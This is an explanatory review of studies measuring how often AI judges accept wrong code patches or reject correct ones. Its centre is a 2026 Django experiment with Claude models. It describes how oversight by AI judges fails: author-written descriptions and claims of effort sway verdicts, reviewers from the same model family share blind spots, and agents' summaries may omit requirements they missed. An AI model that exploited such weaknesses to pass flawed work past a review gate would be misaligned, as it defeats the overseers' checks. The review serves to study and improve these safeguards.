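In the most direct measurement available, AI judges accepted about half of the wrong patches. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had three current Claude models review 90 patches for Django, all of which had passed ordinary tests. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the 55 wrong patches, depending on the model and its level of effort, and rejected between 6% and 20% of the 35 correct ones. These results depend heavily on what counts as a wrong patch. Judges of simpler code often make the opposite mistake and reject correct work.

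### Ninety patches, nine reviews each

The patches came from coding agents' public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues with tests. To find wrong patches that pass those tests, the team used the published results of SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests derived from the official fixes. By the team's count, SWE-ABS rejects 18.6% of the patches that pass the original tests across 39 agents, and 16.7% of those for Django. A judge used after the tests is meant to catch patches like these.

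Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in 2026, each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, for 810 reviews in total. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks, writes and uses tools before it answers. The reviewers could run code but could not see the official fix or look it up online, so anything they knew about it came from training.

For Opus, the team filed its hypotheses, patch list and review prompt with a public registry before the main reviews began. It predicted that Opus would accept fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. It also predicted that medium effort would raise the acceptance rate for wrong patches by at most 15 percentage points over high effort and cost at least 30% less. The team never filed its plan for Sonnet and Haiku, and it replaced that plan's hypotheses after seeing the data, so those results are exploratory.

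The team also changed some labels after the reviews. It had started with 60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones. Language-model agents then rechecked all 90 against seven written rules, each of the three authors checked 30, and Shen ruled on every proposed change. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test was broken. Three went from correct to wrong because the team found an input that the official fix handles and the patch doesn't.

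These corrections improved the reviewers' scores. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of wrong patches and rejected 17% of correct ones, for a Youden's *J* of 0.28. Under the corrected labels, it accepted 45% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of correct ones, for a *J* of 0.49. The team settled its rules before rescoring and rechecked every label, including those the reviewers had agreed with, so the shift need not reflect bias. None of the conclusions about the three hypotheses changed, but correcting eleven labels was enough to move *J* by 0.2. The protocol in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) protects better against bias because its adjudicator sees the maintainers' fix and tests but not the test result or any judge's verdict.

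Shen develops Trust My Bot, whose review gate prompted the study. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. Shen would presumably prefer to find that review gates work, but the paper concludes that no setting is a strong gate.

### What more effort buys

The table gives the results by the corrected labels, with *J* calculated from the counts.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Youden's *J* | Average cost per review |
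|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 0.27 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 0.47 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 0.49 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 0.29 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 0.31 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 0.42 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.16 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.16 | $0.004 |
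| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.38 | $0.008 |

More effort reduced wrong acceptances for every model. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort and accepted only one that it had rejected at low effort, which supports the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis also held for Opus, since its verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only three wrong patches. The third hypothesis failed because medium effort cost 20% less than high effort, not 30% less.

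Opus gained nearly all of its improvement between low and medium effort. The smaller models kept improving up to high effort, so medium may not be enough for a team that moves its gate from Opus to Haiku. With only 55 wrong patches, the 95% interval around Opus's 45% runs from about 33% to 58%. The sample is also too small to show whether Haiku at high effort is worse than Opus at medium effort, which costs twelve times as much.

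Opus skipped its thinking step in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and accepted the patch in all 18. Twelve of those patches were correct and six were wrong. A reviewer that accepts every patch by default never raises a false alarm, so the low false-alarm rate at this setting probably overstates how well Opus checked.

The next table shows what each increase in effort cost.

| Step | Extra cost per review | Extra wrong patches caught | Cost per extra catch |
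|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low to medium | $0.051 | 11 | $0.41 |
| Opus, medium to high | $0.026 | 1 | $2.30 |
| Sonnet, low to medium | $0.004 | 3 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet, medium to high | $0.020 | 6 | $0.30 |
| Haiku, low to medium | $0.001 | 8 | $0.02 |
| Haiku, medium to high | $0.004 | 7 | $0.05 |

These prices apply to a sample in which 61% of the patches are wrong. If only 16.7% were wrong, more of the money would go on reviewing correct patches. Assuming the same error rates, each additional wrong patch Opus caught would then cost about $1.50 when going from low to medium and about $8.40 when going from medium to high.

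At the same 16.7% rate, about 167 of every 1,000 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests would be wrong. Used as a gate, Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 of these and accept 79, and it would also reject about 48 correct patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83.3% to 90.9%, or to 91.2% at high effort. The gate would roughly halve the wrong patches that reach the codebase, but about one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

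Running the same reviewer again would probably not catch many more wrong patches. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict, although with a sample that small the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. Adding a second model would help a little. Opus at medium effort caught 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27, but 22 of these were the same patches. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would still let through 21 of the 55 wrong patches, or 38%.

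### Whether the accepted patches were really wrong

The main objection to these figures is that a patch can fail a SWE-ABS test and still do what the issue asked, because the tests come from the official fix, which may do more than the issue requires. After the Opus reviews, Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue requires the behavior checked by the test that each wrong patch failed. The table shows how many patches in each group the models accepted at high effort.

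| Does the issue require the tested behavior? | Wrong patches | Opus accepted | Sonnet accepted | Haiku accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| No failing test (found wrong by reading) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only six of the 55 patches clearly fail to do something that the issue asks for, and Opus accepted one of them. With six cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so this result doesn't show that Opus does better than 45% on such patches. When the team dropped the 32 patches in the "no" row, Opus's wrong-acceptance rate at high effort was 8 of 23, or 35%. With so few patches left, the two hypotheses about accuracy, that high effort beats low effort and that medium is about as good as high, were no longer supported in any of the three models.

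The reviewers' comments give the objection some support. Across all the settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that the failing test checks. They may have accepted these patches because they judged that the issue didn't require the tested behavior. Their instructions let them pass defects that didn't matter, so this may have been the right decision.

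But the objection doesn't fully account for the reviewers' errors. If the 32 patches are correct, Opus at high effort was wrong to reject 15 of them. Counting all 32 as correct lowers its wrong-acceptance rate to 35% but raises its false-alarm rate from 6% to 25% (17 of 67 correct patches), so its *J* falls from 0.49 to 0.40. The models also accepted patches in the "unclear" and "no" groups at about the same rate, which is hard to explain if they were carefully separating defects the issue covered from those it didn't.

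The split is also uncertain, because the model that made it was one of the reviewers under test and had access to the overall results, and no person checked its answers. If a team wants to reject a patch that satisfies the issue but crashes on an input the official fix handles, the 45% is closer to the right figure than the 35%.

The false alarms can be disputed in the same way. Across the nine settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times. Language models examined the main claim in each rejection and judged that 18 described a real defect that the official fix shares, five described a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and only one described a defect that doesn't occur.

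### When the model remembers the official fix

The issues in SWE-bench Verified predate 2024, so models may have seen the official fixes in training. To test this, Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of each issue and asked it to write the fix. Excluding lines that already appeared in the issue, Opus reproduced 67% of the official fixes' changed lines overall, and all of them for 38 of 67 issues.

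One might expect a reviewer that knows the right answer to be better at spotting a wrong one. The opposite happened:

| Opus's recall of the official fix | Wrong patches | Accepted at low effort | Accepted at medium | Accepted at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 | 79% | 64% | 57% |
| Partial | 26 | 54% | 27% | 31% |

A second analysis supported the same conclusion. Models flagged the reviews in which the judge's memory of the fix seemed decisive. Judges accepted 71% of wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the rest. The team suggests that a judge that recognizes an issue may compare the patch with the fix it remembers and accept the patch if the two are very similar, without checking the patch against the issue and the code.

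This is only a correlation, and well-known issues may also be harder to review. Recall also varied between runs, so seven of the 54 patches in the table would change groups under a second recall test. The team didn't test recall in Sonnet or Haiku. A judge reviewing a company's new private code would have no remembered fixes, and its wrong-acceptance rate could be lower than the one measured here.

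Evidence from security reviews points weakly in the other direction. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compares how often models caught vulnerabilities whose fixes appeared before and after the models' training data ended. After adjustment for the mix of cases, four of the five models with a usable cutoff date did worse on the later ones, by 6.5 to 9.7 percentage points, and one did better by 2.6. All five uncertainty ranges included zero. If memory does help in security reviews, one reason may be that recognizing a known vulnerability is enough to flag it, whereas Opus had to notice how a patch differed from a fix it remembered.

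### Judges that reject correct code

Other studies give the judge a description and a piece of code but don't let it run anything, and many find that it rejects too much. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, from three benchmarks. They asked five models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1) whether each solution met its description.

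*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar test on Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.3 70B of 2024 to Haiku 5.5, judged 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, one module at a time. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment in which eight models from 2023 judged about 2,700 Java and Python functions, most of them written by models. The study compared their verdicts with test results.

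| Judge (release year) | Code judged | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | Java functions, Crupi and colleagues | 50% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | Python functions, Crupi and colleagues | 35% | 54% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | MBPP (basic Python tasks), Jin and Chen | 3.7% | 35.9% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | MBPP, Jin and Chen | 6.6% | 58.5% | 0.35 |
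| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | HumanEval (short Python functions), Jin and Chen | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Verilog modules, Mahmud | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Verilog modules, Mahmud | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Verilog modules, Mahmud | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026), high effort | Django patches, Shen and colleagues | 51% | 11% | 0.38 |

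The last two rows show Haiku accepting 3.5% of the wrong Verilog modules and 51% of the wrong Django patches. A likely explanation is the wrong code itself. The Verilog modules all fail their ordinary tests, and most came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models from 2024. The Django patches had passed their ordinary tests, so the most obvious failures had already been removed. A Verilog module also comes with a full specification, while a Django patch comes with a bug report and a large codebase. Tools can't explain the gap, because Haiku could run code on the Django patches but not on the Verilog.

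A team that measures its judge on code that fails ordinary tests could therefore conclude that the judge misses one fault in thirty, then run it on code that has passed those tests and find that it misses one in two. The team needs to measure the judge on patches that have already passed whatever checks come before it.

Planted defects can also make judges look more reliable than they are. For 42 of the Verilog designs, Mahmud had both a real bug written by a model and an artificial one made by changing a single operation in the correct code. Across 504 judgments of each kind, the twelve judges missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one nine times. Most of the faults in Jin and Chen's buggy programs are also planted, so their low wrong-acceptance rates may understate how often judges accept real bugs.

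The Verilog study also had disputed labels. Six modules with sound logic failed their tests because of simulator quirks. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs the judges had apparently missed. In both studies, a large share of the apparent misses came from cases where the tests themselves were questionable.

Asking a judge for more than a verdict can change both error rates. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for only a yes or a no, it rejected 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs. That rose to 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 87.9% when it had to propose a fix as well. Asking for an explanation cut the number of buggy MBPP programs it accepted from 19 to zero, but GPT-4o's *J* fell from 0.60 to 0.26 because it now rejected most of the correct programs too.

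Their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, and the order seems to matter. Mahmud found that putting the explanation first raised the accuracy of three weaker judges by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, with the verdict still first, didn't help. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. Accuracy changed little for judges that already reasoned at length before answering.

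*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) also finds a modest gain from reasoning. Its judge, OpenAI's 2025 open model gpt-oss, assessed 498 solutions to programming problems in several languages. Balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% when the judge gave a one-word answer to 67.8% when it reasoned for a median of about 1,100 tokens, which raised *J* from 0.25 to 0.36.

Running code may do more to prevent false alarms. When Jin and Chen's models rejected correct code and gave a reason, the reason was a supposed logic error in nearly half of the cases, often without an input that would expose it. In another 14%, it was a requirement that wasn't in the description. In the Django experiment, by contrast, 216 of the 232 rejections came with a demonstration, either an input and its output or a command and its result. The Claude models in that experiment were newer than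 Jin and Chen's, so some of the improvement may come from the models rather than the tools.

### Counting the problems a reviewer finds

A third group of studies measures what share of the known problems in a pull request a model finds. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 merged pull requests with their human review comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. When the models saw only the changes and a short summary, they found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged, according to the abstract, but the detailed results for that condition range from 21% for GPT-4o-mini to 31% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5.2 judged which of the models' comments matched a human one.

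A reviewer that finds 30% of the issues may accept fewer than 70% of the wrong patches, because one serious finding is enough to send a patch back. If a reviewer had an independent 30% chance of finding each of three issues in a pull request, it would find at least one 66% of the time. Human comments may also ask for a clearer design or another test rather than point out a fault. Kumar had no second group of people review the same pull requests, so the study doesn't measure how many of the issues another human would have found. The paper's estimate that people find 50% to 70% of issues comes from earlier research.

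All eight models scored lower at reviewing code when Kumar added material about the surrounding code to the prompt. When the prompt also included outlines of the tests, six of them scored lower still, while the two Mistral models improved slightly but stayed below their original scores. Each prompt was only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, so length is unlikely to be the cause. The models couldn't open files or run anything, and an agent that chooses what to read may do better.

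*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a similar level of detection, with the best systems finding about a third of known defects across 584 cases. The two openly documented setups it tests also couldn't run code. The paper recommends using such systems to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged. Judging a reviewer by its comments can be misleading, since Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects.

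Reported figures for newer systems are much higher. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, its own set of 219 pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, and the best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

Part of the difference from Kumar's 31% comes from the list of problems the models had to find. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes how GitHub built its list from the findings of human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. Problems that AI models had already found are likely to be easier for other models to find. The 66.2% also covers only critical bugs, and GitHub sells the product it was testing. Even on these figures, one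 critical bug in three gets past both models.

### What newer models may have changed

Some of these results are out of date. GPT-4-turbo, which had the 50% wrong-acceptance rate, is from 2023. Of the eight models in Kumar's test, four (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, three (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) came out between late 2025 and early 2026, and the eighth was a small Mistral model. Current systems would probably find more of the issues. The best Verilog judges now almost never reject correct modules, but some newer models still do, including GPT-5.4, which rejected 28.9% of them.

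The Django experiment used models that were current in November 2026, and no later study has repeated it with stronger ones. Anthropic's bug-finding tests suggest that stronger models might do better. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic had nine of its models look for 21 known logic bugs in the source code of four software libraries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, found one, Opus 4.5, from later that year, found five, and Mythos 5.2, from 2026, found 15.

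Memory accounts for some of that improvement. Without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so newer models also seem better at finding unfamiliar bugs. But each model had three attempts per bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs per attempt, far more than a merge gate costing a few cents would allow.

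Anthropic also varied what the model knew about the code's purpose. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. A reviewer of pull requests often has to work out that rule from a short bug report, and for most of the disputed Django patches the rule itself was unclear.

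## Why do judges miss the faults that remain?

Wrong changes that reach a judge tend to have faults that are hard to see. Newer coding models avoid many of the mistakes their predecessors made, and a project's tests usually stop many of the rest before the judge sees them. A judge that caught most of last year's wrong changes can therefore miss many of this year's without having changed itself.

### The spectrum effect

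The measured accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on how ill the patients in the trial were. For example, a scan that finds nearly every advanced tumour may miss many small ones. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A judge's wrong-acceptance rate *m* also depends on the sample, because it is an average over the faults the sample contains.

Suppose the judge accepts 5% of the changes with an easy fault, such as a crash on ordinary input, and 60% of those with a hard one, such as an unhandled special case. Suppose also that, over the year, better coding models and better tests remove nine-tenths of the easy faults but only a quarter of the hard ones.

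| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Wrong changes accepted | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80 | 20 | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| This year | 8 | 15 | about 9 of 23 | 41% |

Fewer wrong changes get through this year, so the team is better off. But if it still relies on last year's 16%, it will expect the judge to accept about four of the 23 wrong changes when it actually accepts nine. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, Youden's *J* has fallen from 0.79 to 0.54.

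The closest evidence for this effect comes from subjects other than code. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then each judged samples of all the models' answers without a reference solution. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong answer, the less often judges rejected it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so shared errors may explain part of this drop, but nearly every judge showed the same decline in all three subjects.

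The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so harder problems alone don't explain why the stronger models' errors were harder to spot. The difficulty of a problem had no consistent effect on how often judges caught a wrong answer. How the answer goes wrong seems to matter. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for contradictions and similar slips, and it found fewer in the stronger models' answers.

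For code, the evidence is less direct. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of wrong Verilog modules and 51% of wrong Django patches, but those two tests differed in more than the type of fault. Jin and Chen found that a model's rate of accepting buggy programs varied strongly between benchmarks, which they attribute partly to the kinds of bug in each. In the Django experiment, Shen and colleagues calculated that differences between patches accounted for 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the choice of model and effort accounted for 5%. Some patches got past almost every reviewer, although a few of those may be correct patches mislabeled as wrong. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would follow one judge across patches from successive generations of a coding model.

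### Errors that the author and the judge share

When a coding model misreads a requirement, it writes code that fits the misreading. A judge trained on much the same text may misread the requirement in the same way and see nothing wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the code's author is not an independent check, and that additional reviewers from that family would mostly miss the same faults. The paper bases this argument on the theory of combining classifiers and presents it as a hypothesis.

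The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two judges each miss half of the wrong changes, and the team rejects a change if either judge objects. If their misses are independent, both miss 25% of the wrong changes. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss 50%, and the second judge adds nothing. In general, when each judge misses a fraction *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

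*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort fall between the two extremes. The share of wrong Django patches that both accepted was 38%, compared with about 24% if their misses had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between their misses.

That correlation needn't come from shared training, because the spectrum effect also produces one. In the table above, two judges with no common history would each miss 41% of this year's wrong changes. If their misses were independent within each kind of fault, both would still miss the same 24% of wrong changes, because the hard faults are hard for both. Multiplying their average miss rates would predict only 17%. To show that two models share blind spots, a study has to find more overlap than difficulty alone would produce.

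Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. On multiple-choice questions, they calculate how often two models would pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns. They then correct for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, using the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies imply. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing, so a high score reflects a tendency to make the same mistakes.

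Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, again without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The correlation between similarity and marks, adjusted for the accuracy of the model being judged, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

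The same study compared 130 models on a public leaderboard and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The questions' difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued since early 2025, choosing a judge from another company offers less protection than it used to. But these are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and a patch can be wrong in many more ways than an answer chosen from ten options.

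The nearest follow-up on code is a smaller experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were code modules, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then reviewed the work in new sessions. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their combined correct findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. One Opus review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Opus reviews.

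This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the code modules, a single Opus review scored higher than a review by any other model. The comparison is also weakly supported, because the Opus records contain no raw model output, and Song discarded one set of 30 after finding most of its text inside the script that had written the files. Because the errors were planted rather than made by Opus, the experiment can show whether two reviewers miss the same faults but provides little evidence about whether a model overlooks its own.

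Many teams rely on the arrangement that these studies question. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and an AI agent had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the same product did both. The share varied widely by product. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96% of its own pull requests in this set, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's. These figures are for products, and two products can run on the same underlying model, so the number of changes reviewed by the model that wrote them is unknown.

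### Whether judges prefer their own work

A judge might also favour its own output because it recognises or prefers the style, even when it could have detected the fault. Researchers call this self-preference. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the code in another style could reduce self-preference but not a shared error, because a judge that misinterprets the requirement will do so whoever wrote the code.

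Measuring self-preference is harder than it looks. Crupi and colleagues use a coefficient for code that averages the difference between the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the test result. Each wrong function that the judge accepts adds 1 to the total, and each correct one that it rejects subtracts 1. When a fraction *w* of an author's functions are wrong, the coefficient is therefore

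*wm* − (1 − *w*)*f*

so it depends on how good the author is. A judge that accepts 50% of wrong code and rejects 5% of correct code, whoever wrote it, would get 0.23 for an author who is wrong half the time and −0.02 for one who is wrong 5% of the time. It would look lenient toward the weaker author although it treats both the same. The two kinds of mistake can also cancel, so a judge that gets every verdict wrong can have a coefficient of 0. A fairer comparison would set the judge's *m* on its own wrong code against its *m* on other models' wrong code of similar difficulty.

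Studies of general answers face the same difficulty. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may score its own answers highly because they are good, and proposes subtracting an independent "gold" judgment of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model's wrong answers are to questions it can't solve, where it is likely to misjudge anyone's answer. When the study compared self-preferring votes with votes in cases where self-preference was impossible by design, only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant.

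Self-preference therefore seems real but smaller than early reports suggested, and nobody has yet shown that it is a main reason faulty code gets through. The GitHub data show no obvious leniency either. Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, when reviewing their own work. Most of that difference came from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss the most important fault.

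### Comments, descriptions and claims of effort

A pull request comes with a title, a description, comments in the code, and often a statement that the tests pass. These can change a judge's verdict even though they don't affect what the code does.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of code samples, one good and one bad, and changed only the wording around them. They tried twelve kinds of cue, including an appeal to authority, a preference for longer answers, emotional language, and a note that one sample was a refined version. The tasks were writing code, repairing it, and writing unit tests. Accuracy rose when the cue pointed to the good sample and fell, sometimes steeply, when it pointed to the bad one. On unit tests, the accuracy of a judge based on one of OpenAI's GPT models fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt contained distracting material.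 The other two judges were open Qwen models, one with only three billion parameters, so the largest effects may not carry over to current systems.

In a real pull request, the cues nearly always favour acceptance, because the author writes the description. If they affect a gate as they affect these comparisons, they lower the false-alarm rate *f* and raise *m*. The Django experiment probably understates this effect, because Shen and colleagues withheld the coding agents' messages from the reviewers. Even without those messages, the lowest wrong-acceptance rate in that experiment was 45%.

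Cues can also be in the code itself. Moon and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that adding redundant material to a program swayed judges even though the program worked as before. Order also matters when a judge compares two versions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested judges against developers' preferences, using two measures of accuracy that treat the order of the answers differently. The measures differed by 8 to 24 percentage points for leading commercial models and by 10 to 45 points for models trained as judges. A gate that evaluates one change at a time avoids this problem.

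Showing the judge more of the author's work doesn't reliably help. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the full record of a coding agent's session, including its steps, logs and closing summary. The full record didn't give any of the six the best balance between catching faults and accepting good patches, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions with it. The experiment doesn't show whether the confident summary misled the judges or the relevant detail got lost in a long text. In a separate test, agents' self-reports did reveal 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had created, but a team can't count on an agent to report a requirement that it overlooked or misunderstood.

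### What the judge can't see

Omissions are especially hard to spot because a patch shows the lines that changed, and the missing code isn't among them. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 154 issues in Python projects and checked the results with the official tests. Of the 101 failures, 76 were omissions, nine broke something that had worked, and 16 contained no code change.

In one case, the task was to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a search option. GPT-5.4 added a test and a check that the value was in the pair (True, False). The patch looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check still accepts 1.

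When Llama-3.1-8B saw only the changed code, it accepted all nine Django patches that had omissions. GPT-4.1 did better but caught only 27%. In another test, the researchers deleted one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct patches. Adding a section that named the missing piece raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%. Adding the section's heading alone didn't produce the improvement, so the judges needed the content.

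Someone has to work out what might be missing, and an automatically generated list of suspected faults that haven't been checked can raise false alarms as well as detections. With such a list, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective Django patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. When given the results of the official tests instead, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. Those tests also defined the right answer, so this mainly shows that a judge can use a decisive result when it has one.

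Some requirements are known only to the maintainers or appear only in other parts of the project. The reviewers in the Django experiment could read the whole codebase, yet in 163 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway. In another 106 it raised no concern, and more searching would help only with these reviews. When the reviewer did raise a concern, it had to decide whether the behaviour mattered, which the issue often didn't specify.

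Giving judges more context has had mixed results. Kumar's reviewers found fewer problems when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. In Song's experiment, the two Gemini models scored 2 to 3 points higher without the original request, while GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. Song didn't test whether those differences were larger than chance would produce. Context seems to help when it settles the disputed point, as in the test with deleted branches, and may distract a judge when it doesn't.

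### Judges trained on older models' mistakes

Some teams train a smaller model to judge, using examples of good and bad outputs from the models available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the models being judged improve. The researchers divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three judges, with three training methods each, to pick the correct answer from pairs written by the weak group.

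All nine judges did worse on answers from the strong group, losing between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Some of that loss may occur because the strong group's errors are harder for any judge, but some came from outdated training. Judges retrained on the strong group's answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on such answers than judges trained on the weak group's, so newer training examples could recover part of the loss. On the weak group's answers, the retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the original judges.

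The losses are small compared with the drop from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues measured, though the tasks differ, since choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone. Singh and colleagues didn't test code, and most of the code judges in the studies above are prompted general-purpose models. The spectrum effect is the larger worry for those judges, and they have no set of old examples to replace.

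### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

Judges improve too, at least on easy faults. The best recent judges make almost no mistakes on the Verilog modules where models a year or two older failed, and Anthropic's newest models find many more bugs than their predecessors.

Better judges have helped less with the faults that remain after testing. At high effort, Opus accepted only slightly fewer of the wrong Django patches than Haiku did and cost about 15 times as much, but the sample is too small to rule out a larger difference. Both models come from the same developer and generation, so the result is weak evidence about a model two generations ahead.

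Zhou and colleagues tested judges with a much wider range of ability, measured by how many of the problems each judge could solve. For problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, a *J* of 0.30, and on hard problems in the other subjects it barely rose. One reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

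The advantage of a strong judge also shrank as the authors improved. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B discard answers they thought were wrong, then measured how much the share of correct answers rose. For strong authors, neither judge raised it by more than about 10 percentage points. Today's judges could solve many of the problems that GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, couldn't, but the authors have improved too. If a team upgrades both, its judge may catch no larger a share of the faults than before.

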